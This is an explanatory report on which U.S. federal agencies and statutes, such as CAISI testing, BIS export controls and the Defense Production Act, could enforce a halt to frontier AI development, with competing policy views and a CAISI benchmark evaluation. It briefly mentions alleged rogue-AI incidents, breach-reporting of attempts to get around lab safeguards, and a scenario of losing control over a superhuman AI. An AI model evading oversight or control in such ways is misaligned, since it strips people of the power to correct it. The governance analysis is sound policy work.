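# Federal institutions that could enforce a future halt to AI development in the United States

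## What the 2025 policy turn removed and what it left in place

A halt to AI development is an enforced stop to training or deploying AI models above a stated level of capability or computing power. A slowdown limits the pace of development, for instance by capping how much computing power developers may add in a year. A pause is a halt intended to be temporary. A company that voluntarily shelves a model has also stopped, but it can resume at any time without permission.

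No U.S. federal agency is responsible for enforcing a halt to AI development. In January 2025, the second Trump administration began dismantling the previous administration's AI safety policy and speeding up AI development, but it left many older programs and legal powers in place. The Commerce Department still tests AI models and controls exports of advanced chips. The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), a Korean War law that lets the president direct, fund and survey industry for national defense, also survived the policy change. None of these was designed to stop AI research, and whether they could be used to do so depends on what a halt requires.

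### What a halt requires

The usual target of a halt is the frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Which models qualify changes as models improve, so a government needs a concrete criterion, such as a test of what a model can do. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order (the June 2 order) that set up voluntary government testing of frontier models before release. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the National Security Agency is to use a secret benchmark to decide which models count as frontier models.

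The other option is to measure the computation used to train a model. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model over and over, and every adjustment takes computer operations. One such operation is a FLOP, and the total over the whole training run is the model's training compute. Under President Biden, the government set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for most models. An AI chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach it, and 30,000 such chips would need a little under six weeks, assuming they ran at peak speed throughout, which real chips rarely do. Running that many chips takes a data center. Training compute can also be calculated in advance, before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. However, it doesn't measure how dangerous a model is, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations.

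An export license is the government's permission to send a controlled good or technology to a particular buyer abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department agency, issues these licenses under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). A license requirement works as a ban whenever BIS denies the license.

An enforced halt needs five things: knowledge of who is training what, a judgment of danger, legal power to order a stop, a way to check compliance, and the ability to last. The government has to know who is training what before it can order a stop, because the order has to name somebody. That information can come from reports that developers must file, records of who bought the chips, or the power bills of data centers. Judging danger is harder, because someone has to find that a model, or a class of models that nobody has trained yet, crosses the stated level.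 A president has to accept that finding, and it then has to hold up in court against companies with a great deal of money at stake.

Federal officials get their legal powers from statutes or the Constitution. A president can use an executive order to direct how officials use those powers, but not to give them new ones. This explains much of what disappeared in 2025 and what remained.

Checking compliance matters because a developer that continues in secret gains on every developer that obeys. A halt also has to outlast the first injunction, the next budget fight and perhaps the president who ordered it, since developers keep the chips, staff and half-trained models they would need to resume. A slowdown is harder to check than a halt because an inspector who finds a training run also has to work out whether it fits under the cap, whereas during a halt finding a forbidden run is enough to establish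 a violation.

### The turn, from January to December 2025

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which Biden had signed in October 2023. The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, opened by describing AI's promise and its dangers, including fraud, disinformation, lost jobs and risks to national security. It also required developers to report their largest training runs. Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which directed officials to find and undo what agencies had done on Biden's instructions. A 2026 White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes this as the elimination of "overreaching and harmful AI policies".

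Biden had based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, so when Trump revoked Biden's order, the duty ended but the statute stayed in force. As long as Congress keeps the underlying powers in place, Trump or a later president could quickly issue a similar order, and the next president could withdraw it just as quickly.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute, the department's model-testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center continued testing models after "safety" was dropped from its name. It could not order a developer to do anything under either name. By October 2026 the department had renamed the center again, this time abbreviating the name as CAISSI.

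The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. According to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*, the plan's premise is that winning the AI race is imperative for both national security and the economy. The plan called for a review of federal rules to find any that hindered AI. It binds no company, and AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI policy documents, classes it as applying mainly to the government itself. Some passages contrast with the plan's deregulatory tone, including one that assigns CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks and one that recommends exploring ways to confirm where advanced chips are. The administration was therefore recommending speed while keeping some of the tools that would be useful for a slower policy.

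The last step of the year targeted state laws, the most obvious substitute for federal reporting rules. California had enacted a transparency law for frontier developers in September 2025, and other states were preparing their own. In December Trump signed the order published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which the White House said was meant to protect AI companies from the cost of complying with many different state laws. On 9 January 2026 Attorney General Pam Bondi announced a Justice Department task force, formed under the order, to challenge such laws in court. The order itself left the state laws in place, because a president cannot override them without a court or Congress. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) still listed the administration's national framework as an unenacted proposal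 in July 2026.

The June 2, 2026 order then moved the government partway back toward examining models before release, on terms that outsiders cannot easily assess. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models so that Congress could see it while writing its own rules.

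### Washington in late 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary commitment. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is to monitor the models' capabilities and behavior, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and appoint an independent board committee to receive all the resulting reports. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

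The accord deals with two of the five needs, judgment and checking, and leaves both to the companies. None of its four layers sets a level of capability at which training has to stop. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also names no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. The accord's text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Even if that happened, the steps would still be rules about auditing, which would not be enough to enforce a halt.

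On the same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which has federal agencies write "super intelligence" wherever they used to write "artificial intelligence". The legal effect is small for now because, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the new term takes on the old statutory definition and federal law still covers the same technologies. But the order also gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days (until 28 November) to propose a new definition for Congress to enact. Contracts, grants and reporting obligations use the existing definition, so a new one could widen or narrow their reach. Any statute that authorized a halt would also have to define which technologies it covered. Kratsios had shown his leanings on 23 September, when he argued before the UN Security Council against new international governance structures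 that could constrain innovation.

Five days after the accord, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report, names three other leaders: Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. The force answers to Trump and his chief of staff.

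What the force may do is less clear, because the White House has released little and most of the public detail comes from the Wall Street Journal's account of its charter, which Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* relays. The force is to review how the government learns of hacks, breaches and other AI incidents, and to recommend how federal agencies could respond better under their existing authorities. Officials told the Journal that industry would remain the primary manager of risk. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds that the charter raises the question of whether AI laboratories should have a legal duty to report breaches and attempts to get around their safeguards. The force has 120 days from 4 October to report, or until about 1 February 2027, and the White House can then extend its work or hand it to an agency.

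A survey of existing authorities is roughly what a government would want before ordering a halt, but nothing public suggests that Clayton's group is writing one for that purpose. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Journal. El Cronista found no sign that the group has powers of its own or any part in enforcing the accord. Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts, objected that it lacked a durable strategy backed by congressional authorization.

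Two departments on its edges do have the power to compel. Ferguson has said that his commission is investigating AI companies over alleged rogue-AI incidents, according to Townhall (2026), a conservative outlet that sides with the administration on regulation. The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it will coordinate criminal and civil enforcement, serve as the department's contact with Clayton's force, and absorb the January task force on state laws. Both bodies pursue unlawful conduct, and training a very capable model is not in itself unlawful.

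Democrats won both houses of Congress in the election of 3 November 2026 and take over in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. These majorities are too small to override a veto, which takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate, and most bills need 60 senators to reach a vote. Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto", though he also expected to make deals at some point. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) notes that the two parties will have to agree on some must-pass bills, including the twelve that fund the government each year. If Congress creates any new power over AI that Trump does not actively want, it will most likely do so through those must-pass bills.

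Congress can investigate more easily than it can legislate, because committees can issue subpoenas without the president's signature. Incoming chairs have promised inquiries into AI companies, chip exports and the White House's ties to industry, which would give Congress an irregular way to learn what developers are doing. Congress has not settled how to organize this work. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, the likely speaker, had not ruled out a select panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against the idea to protect their own territory. A roadmap from the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, calls for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. The same election left Democrats with 30 governorships, so more state laws may soon conflict with the December 2025 order.

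### What survives

The table compares the surviving institutions and powers with the five needs, of which the ability to last is the least well covered. Every entry rests on a statute or an office that predates the turn, and the administration still uses some of them actively. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 alone, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centers and put seven Southeast Asian companies on its export blacklist.

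| Institution or power | Needs it could serve | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center | Judgment of danger; checking compliance | Operates under its third name, with no power to compel developers |
| Chip export controls, which BIS runs | Knowledge of who holds chips; checking compliance; legal power over chips that leave the country | In active use, with a new interim rule since 16 November |
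| ECRA controls on technology, including its release to foreign nationals inside the United States ("deemed exports") | Legal power to order a stop | An export order took two models offline in June 2026 |
| DPA allocation power, over the distribution of materials, services and facilities | Legal power to order a stop | No known use to stop AI training; lapses unless Congress renews it |
| DPA section 705, the power to demand information from companies | Knowledge of who is training what | Biden's reporting duty ended in January 2025; the power lapses unless Congress renews it |
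| DPA section 708, an antitrust defense for agreements between companies | Ability to last, for a stop that companies agree on | Permanent law, but only for agreements that the government approves |

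## Four views of what the surviving institutions are worth to a halt

Lawyers, advocates and officials hold four views of the surviving powers. Some want to build on them. Others think they are too weak to stop anything and want Congress to pass new laws. Writers at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, think these powers already give the president too much discretion, and the White House thinks stopping AI would help America's rivals. Few of them discuss a halt itself. Most are debating whether the government should have the smaller power to check or block a dangerous model, and some who support that power oppose a halt.

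### Build on what exists

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo from the legal research group Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), surveys what a president could do without Congress. It was written while Biden's executive order was in force. The memo describes a full oversight system, in which the government tracks and licenses AI hardware, the training of frontier models and their release. It concludes that existing law can't support such a system, but ranks statutes that could support parts of it. The ranking deliberately includes powers that no president is likely to use, and the memo doesn't estimate the odds that any of them would survive a lawsuit.

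The table lists the main statutes in the memo's order, with the author's estimate of how likely the government was to use them.

| Authority | How it could restrict AI development | The memo's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Allocate chips only to developers that meet licensing conditions, or order other developers to put different work first | Some further use for AI oversight reasonably likely, but this one unlikely |
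| Export controls | Require a license before a developer shares non-public software or data with foreign nationals | New uses likely in the near future |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which covers dealings with foreigners in a declared emergency | Make US developers pass a safety evaluation before they sell AI services abroad | In use at the time, to make cloud companies identify foreign customers |
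| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Close or seize computers and data centers in a national emergency | Unlikely |
| Conditions on federal contracts and grants | Bar recipients of federal money from training frontier models without set safeguards | Reasonably likely in some form |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Sue over unsafe releases as unfair or deceptive, and demand deletion of a model in a settlement | Unlikely for licensing, somewhat likely for tracking |

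Export controls have since gone furthest. BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement at once, without the public comment that a new rule normally needs. Nvidia received one in August 2022 about chip sales to China and Russia. According to the memo, export controls could in theory also cover the creation and release of models, though BIS had mostly used them for hardware. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that led the company to withdraw two models worldwide. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) describes this as the first enforcement of export controls on access to an AI model and considers the legal framework plausible. The episode is the strongest evidence that current law reaches further than people assume, but it concerned finished models, and a halt would also have to stop training.

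The memo's most direct tool for halting training is the DPA's allocation power, which no administration has used since the end of the Cold War. Section 708 of the act, which gives companies an antitrust defense for government-approved agreements, could support a halt that the companies themselves want. The memo's examples include agreements to pause or set a common pace for larger training runs.

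Other lawyers are more doubtful about the list. A Lawfare analysis of whether a president could order companies to submit models for vetting dismisses IEEPA and the Communications Act because courts would probably reject such stretched readings of them. It finds the DPA an unlikely basis too. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that Trump imposed under emergency powers. According to War on the Rocks, that ruling rested on the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, courts expect clear authorization from Congress before the executive claims power over a matter of great economic or political importance, which a halt to frontier AI would almost certainly be.

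LawAI's more recent argument relies less on finding unused powers in old statutes. In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter, LawAI's director, and Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow there, argue that governments should avoid restrictive rules for now and spend heavily on the capacity to regulate later. They assume that AI as disruptive as the Industrial Revolution could arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what form it will take, and that it will need some government oversight. Recruiting experts and setting up secure ways to share information takes years, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will probably be too late.

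Their proposals would place little burden on developers. They estimate that the reporting rule BIS proposed under Biden would have required about five companies to email the agency once every few months. They also propose writing CAISI into statute with more money and a broader mandate, and protecting employees who report serious dangers even when no one has broken a law.

Winter and Bullock don't want a halt. They consider a treaty against frontier AI development bad policy, with "no realistic chance of becoming law in the near future". But they ask people who favor stricter measures to support their proposals, and Bullock (2026) argues that someone convinced of the need for restriction should still prefer these proposals to the status quo. That argument seems right, though limited, because an agency that knows who is training what, and can test the results, is useful to a government that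 later decides to halt development, whatever the agency's founders intended.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants much of the same groundwork because it does want a halt. Researchers at the nonprofit consider human extinction the default result of building superhuman AI soon. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call for an "Off Switch", or "the technical, legal, and institutional infrastructure" for stopping AI development on demand. They favor eventually using it worldwide, perhaps for decades. They also argue that people who doubt that AI itself is dangerous have reason to want an Off Switch, since the ability to monitor and restrict frontier models would help against terrorism and other threats.

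*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) argues that preparations can't wait for agreement on a halt: "Without significant effort now, it will be difficult to halt in the future." Every plan it examines needs substantial control over computing power, through tracking chips, monitoring data centers or restricting chip manufacture, and chips become harder to track as they spread. MIRI's researchers have also tried to shape the federal institutions. MIRI's *Technical Governance Team* page lists their comments to BIS on the proposed reporting rule and to the US AI Safety Institute on its misuse guidance.

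Some people defend CAISI for its role in ordinary oversight. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends that CAISI lead the testing of frontier models instead of the intelligence and cyber agencies, because a standards body that works under public agreements is more transparent than a classified benchmark. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a science-policy group, told the Associated Press that she wants "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to make these decisions (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

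She and Nicholas Garcia doubt that an agency alone can provide that independence. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), they argue that recent Supreme Court decisions, including one on the president's control of the Federal Trade Commission, will erode neutral technical oversight by federal agencies. They want Congress to create a clearinghouse that accredits private auditors and assigns them to developers, who couldn't pick their own. Fees from companies that opt in would fund it. Their plan keeps a role for government, but they start from the view that the existing institutions are too weak.

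### Too small and too dependent on the White House

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and has no permanent director. Two former officials told the AP, in a story carried by ABC News, that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people see an advantage in this, since closeness to the president could bring prominence and money. But it creates a problem for a halt, because the president's staff could soften or suppress a finding of danger before anyone outside saw it.

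The voluntary review of frontier models has a similar weakness. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says the administration reportedly finalized its framework in early August and declined to publish it, so a court can't easily tell whether officials are following it.

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), treats the events of June as evidence that Washington is already restricting models without a law designed for the purpose. The administration took action against Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, which the paper says together amounted to "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". ARI proposes a federal statute that meets a set of minimum conditions. The three leading developers also support federal legislation and have each published a blueprint for it, although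 a developer's blueprint need not include anything close to a halt.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, also wants Congress to act, mainly because of how the government treated Anthropic. He thinks that if the federal government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must set the standards and the process. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for something similar days before his company received the letter. He wanted the government to be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, and he wanted protection against political favoritism.

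Stopping research and training raises a larger legal problem. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal framework for constraining dangerous AI, argues that the authority to do this has to come from Congress. Mark and Scher expect First Amendment problems even with a statute. A system for classifying AI research as secret would be a "classic prior restraint", a ban on speech before it happens, which American courts are very reluctant to allow. They think the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. They cite the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent.

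Aaron Scher of MIRI co-wrote both this paper and the call for an Off Switch, and the two positions are consistent. He wants the government to start building the means to stop AI development because he thinks it does not yet have them.

Congress has shown little sign of providing them. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a federal program for evaluating advanced AI, but Winter and Bullock say it was treated as a messaging bill with no serious chance of passing. In September 2026 Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass a bill requiring an AI "kill switch" that companies would control. In *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, Everett and Gold (2026) report that he thought a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably also before the new Congress arrived in January. The new Congress will still face Trump's veto.

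How much this record counts against a halt depends on how long current policy lasts. Barnett and Scher call the light-touch approach "extremely unsafe", but they don't expect it to last, because they have seen no credible account of how it would stay stable once AI becomes important to military and economic power. They expect governments to get more involved. MIRI's researchers also offer their proposed treaty as a long-term goal that governments will not adopt soon. On this view, federal policy since 2025 is a reason to doubt an early halt, but much weaker evidence about what federal officials will want after a serious accident.

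The June order complicates the claim that existing powers are too weak. Anthropic withdrew both models within hours of a single letter, probably faster than any new statute would allow. Opponents of executive discretion cite the same episode as their main example.

### Too much power without a judge

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute argues in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026) that the voluntary testing program became compulsory as soon as the government punished a company outside it. He calls the result a "licensing system in disguise" and considers it worse in some ways than open licensing, which he also opposes.

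Londoño compares it with the Food and Drug Administration, which has to approve a medicine before anyone can sell it. He thinks this model would be bad for AI because officials could use it to punish companies they disliked. But the FDA works within limits that Congress set, has to give technical reasons tied to specific risks, and offers companies a predictable process. By Londoño's account, the government had no expert report to justify its restrictions on Anthropic, relied on verbal evidence that originated with another company, and lifted the restrictions after private talks. When the models returned after a few weeks, the industry still had no public standard, and he writes that "no one knows what would make them safe enough to release."

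A Cato Institute commentary published after the November election describes a narrower power. No official could shut down a model without first persuading a judge, even in an emergency, though courts could hear urgent cases quickly. One named agency would bring the case and would have to prove the model dangerous, rather than the developer having to prove it safe. The commentary acknowledges that this would slow the response to a real emergency, but argues that the protection is worth the delay because an official who can shut down a model at will can also use that power to censor what it produces.

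A judge would also need a standard. The commentary favors the approach in a draft bill from Anthropic, which defines a catastrophic risk as one of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Cato considers the exact numbers debatable but says vague thresholds would let officials choose whom to target.

This fear extends beyond libertarians. Winter and Bullock left wider emergency powers off their list of proposals because a government could abuse them to concentrate power in its own hands. Their example is the government's dispute with Anthropic over a military contract, in which officials appeared to use powers meant for wartime and foreign adversaries to punish a domestic company for lawful negotiating positions. Yet cutting off a developer or forcing it to change a model is also something they might want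 a president to be able to do quickly in a real emergency.

Cato's safeguards are better suited to action against a dangerous model than to a halt. A judge can weigh test results from an existing model, but an order against all training above some level of computing power would cover models that nobody has built, and the government could offer only forecasts about those. Londoño even considers it an advantage that the FDA can't act on "broad concerns about perceived capacity or computing power", though much the same concerns might lead someone to set a compute threshold. If Congress adopted Cato's rules in full, the government could probably stop the release of a model that had failed a test, but it would struggle to stop the next training run.

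The proposal still has advantages for supporters of a halt. An order that a judge has approved under a clear statute has already passed a challenge that would otherwise come later, and a company would find it harder to dismiss as political retaliation.

### Institutions for staying ahead

The people who now run federal AI policy reject a halt on its merits. Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, told CNBC on 30 September that he opposed a pause while other countries kept developing the technology. "I don't think any American should think that that's a good strategy," he said, as quoted in KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). He later told the Wall Street Journal that "not being first increases the identified, and unidentified, risks, particularly from our adversaries," Townhall reports.

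Trump has made the same argument about commerce, warning that a slowdown could help Chinese companies, according to ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). He opened the July 2025 AI Action Plan by calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", as quoted in PYMNTS's *SEC Forms Task Force Promoting 'Responsible AI Integration'*. An official who takes that as the goal of federal policy will see CAISI's tests and BIS's controls as ways to protect an American lead.

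Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports Clayton's view that consumer-protection and product-liability laws, together with the Justice Department and other agencies, can deal with harm from AI. He compares AI with aviation, where he says the country promoted both the industry and its safety. The comparison also supports his critics, because American aviation regulators can refuse to certify an aircraft and can ground a whole fleet, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, while no AI regulator has an equivalent power under a law written for AI.

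The June order provides some evidence for the White House's concern about rivals. A second Lawfare article describes how foreign developers and governments used the episode to promote alternatives to American models. Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised a model with frontier capability "without the risk of export controls". A sudden American ban can evidently push customers elsewhere. A halt that included China would have different effects, but Trump said on 29 September that he did not want to work with President Xi Jinping on governing AI, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*.

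Winter and Bullock accept part of the argument about rivals. They think AI research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian countries if democracies restricted it, so they doubt that restriction at home would reduce the chance of catastrophe in the long run. Barnett and Scher reply that winning the race would not remove the danger. They examine a scenario in which the US government races to build advanced AI and uses it to control development elsewhere. In their own judgment, this scenario carries high risks of war, lasting authoritarian rule and loss of control over the AI itself. The underlying disagreement is over whether a superhuman system would obey the country that built it. Clayton has a strong reason to want such a system in American hands if it would obey, but being first offers much less protection if it would not.

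David Sacks, Clayton's predecessor as AI czar and still an adviser to Trump, has backed the idea of AI companies slowing down on their own, but he objects to the government taking part. According to KUNR, he told the companies' leaders to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down.

### The questions that divide them

These views differ on whether the government can see enough of what developers are doing, whether its powers cover training inside the country, whether an order to stop would last, and whether a halt could work without these institutions. Nobody in the debate has answered all four questions directly, so some of the predictions below are inferred from people's positions on related points.

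**Can the government see enough?** Winter and Bullock expect that officials could learn a lot from a light reporting duty, because so few companies build the most advanced models. Frontier training is fairly visible now because it takes many thousands of advanced chips, but MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher warn that this could change. Supporters of a new statute predict that voluntary testing will show officials only what developers choose to reveal. The Cato commentary is mostly about limiting what officials can do with such knowledge, but it also proposes a national database of data centers' energy and water use to help local communities make decisions. An inspector could use the same figures to find large training sites. Clayton's group is studying better reporting of hacks and breaches, which would alert the White House to accidents but reveal little about a training run that was going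 well.

**Do federal powers reach training inside the country?** LawAI's survey predicts that they can do so in part, through untested uses of the DPA and export controls. A control on model weights could also affect training indirectly, because under Rozenshtein's reading it would cut off employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. Mark and Scher predict that controlling research will require an act of Congress. Londoño worries about pressure as well as formal authority, because a president who can threaten a company's exports or government contracts may get it to obey on matters that no statute covers. Clayton's position implies that the government does not need to reach training, because existing law can deal with the harms that AI causes.

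**Would an order last?** Supporters of building on existing law can point to how fast BIS acts, but LawAI declined to estimate how any of these powers would fare in court. Those who find the institutions too weak expect an order to last only as long as the president wants it to. The restrictions on Anthropic fit that prediction, since the government lifted them after a few weeks. Cato's writers would want an order to fail if no judge had approved it, but they would give a court-approved order stronger legal standing, at least if it targeted a specific model. Clayton's reasoning implies that even a lawful halt would come under pressure as soon as a rival appeared to be catching up.

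**Could a halt do without these institutions?** Sacks's answer suggests that companies could slow down tomorrow if they wanted to. LawAI's memo casts some doubt on this, because it attributes developers' lack of cooperation on safety to fear of antitrust enforcement, and the protection in section 708 requires the president's approval. The Cato commentary suggests making companies pay for damage their AI agents cause. This would rely on courts and could make developers more careful without ordering them to stop. MIRI's researchers think a lasting halt has to be international, so in their view American agencies could never be enough. They still want governments to be able to track chips and inspect data centers, which some agency would have to do in the United States.

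## Whether the federal model-testing center could judge danger and check compliance

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement institute. CAISI can't compel developers to cooperate, so it can test an unreleased model only with the developer's consent.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements in August 2024, when the center was still the US AI Safety Institute. Both companies later renegotiated their agreements to fit CAISI's new instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements on 5 May 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports that these three agreements let the center test a model before and after its release,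 and that developers may supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. Versions without safeguards are valuable because they let the center measure what a model is able to do. A public model will usually refuse to help design a nerve agent, so testing it mostly measures how well it refuses.

By May the center had completed more than 40 evaluations of models before their release. The agreements, as publicly described, cover models but not the training runs that produce them.

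### One evaluation from start to finish

The center has published several reports on Chinese models because Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to study them and publish the results. NIST gave this explanation in September 2025, when it released a report on DeepSeek. A report on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, followed that November. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, released on 1 May 2026, gives the fullest account of how the center tests models.

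DeepSeek had published V4 Pro's weights, so the center could run the model on rented chips without asking anyone. Testers used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced one of its published scores to check that they had set the model up correctly. They had committed to nine benchmarks beforehand, which kept them from picking tests that gave a preferred answer. Two of the nine use questions that the public can't see, so developers are unlikely to have trained on them. On the hacking test and PortBench, a programming test, each model worked as an agent, taking repeated steps with software tools. It had a budget of one million weighted tokens (roughly, pieces of text, adjusted for cost).

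| Domain and benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking: CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (estimated from part of the test) |
| Software: SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software: PortBench (non-public) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Science: FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Science: GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
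| Abstract reasoning: ARC-AGI-2 (non-public set) | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% |
| Mathematics: OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics: PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics: SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| Overall rating | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

The overall rating comes from item response theory, a method for grading students who take different exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and assumes the model answers correctly with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ))). A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty answers it correctly half the time. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. The five domains count equally, so the single hacking test counts as much as the three mathematics exams together.

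On the center's scale, 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 460 points, so its odds are about 12 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

The center concluded that V4 Pro trailed the American frontier by about eight months. By DeepSeek's own figures, it matched models about two months old. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics exams but fell well behind it on both non-public tests. This is a good reason for a government to keep its own tests instead of relying on developers' results. The center also found that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks where it compared costs.

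### The June 2 order, step by step

Five weeks later Trump shifted the main responsibility for testing models away from the center. Anthropic had revealed in April that its Mythos model was extraordinarily good at finding weaknesses in computer networks, and officials had argued since then about how closely to examine such models. Trump called off a signing ceremony in late May, saying he disliked parts of the draft order. Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* reports that the final order cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30.

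The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to build a classified test of models' hacking ability and decide what level makes a model a "covered frontier model". A developer can then ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's head and, where appropriate, other defense officials.

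If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". These partners get the model early, partly to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure, so the public may wait longer. The developer and the government choose the partners together. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* points out that the order gives no criteria for the choice.

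The order gives the government no way to block a release. After waiting 30 days, a developer may release its model regardless of what the testers found. The test also covers only hacking, so the ability to help someone make a pathogen would not make a model qualify.

The order does not mention CAISI. The three lead agencies must consult the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, among others when they design the system, but the NSA's director does not have to consult the secretary about a particular model.

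Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objected that a company can decline to hand over its model but can't decline the label, which rests on "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). His reading of the text is correct. In practice, the NSA can test a public model through ordinary access, but it would struggle to label an unreleased one without the developer's help.

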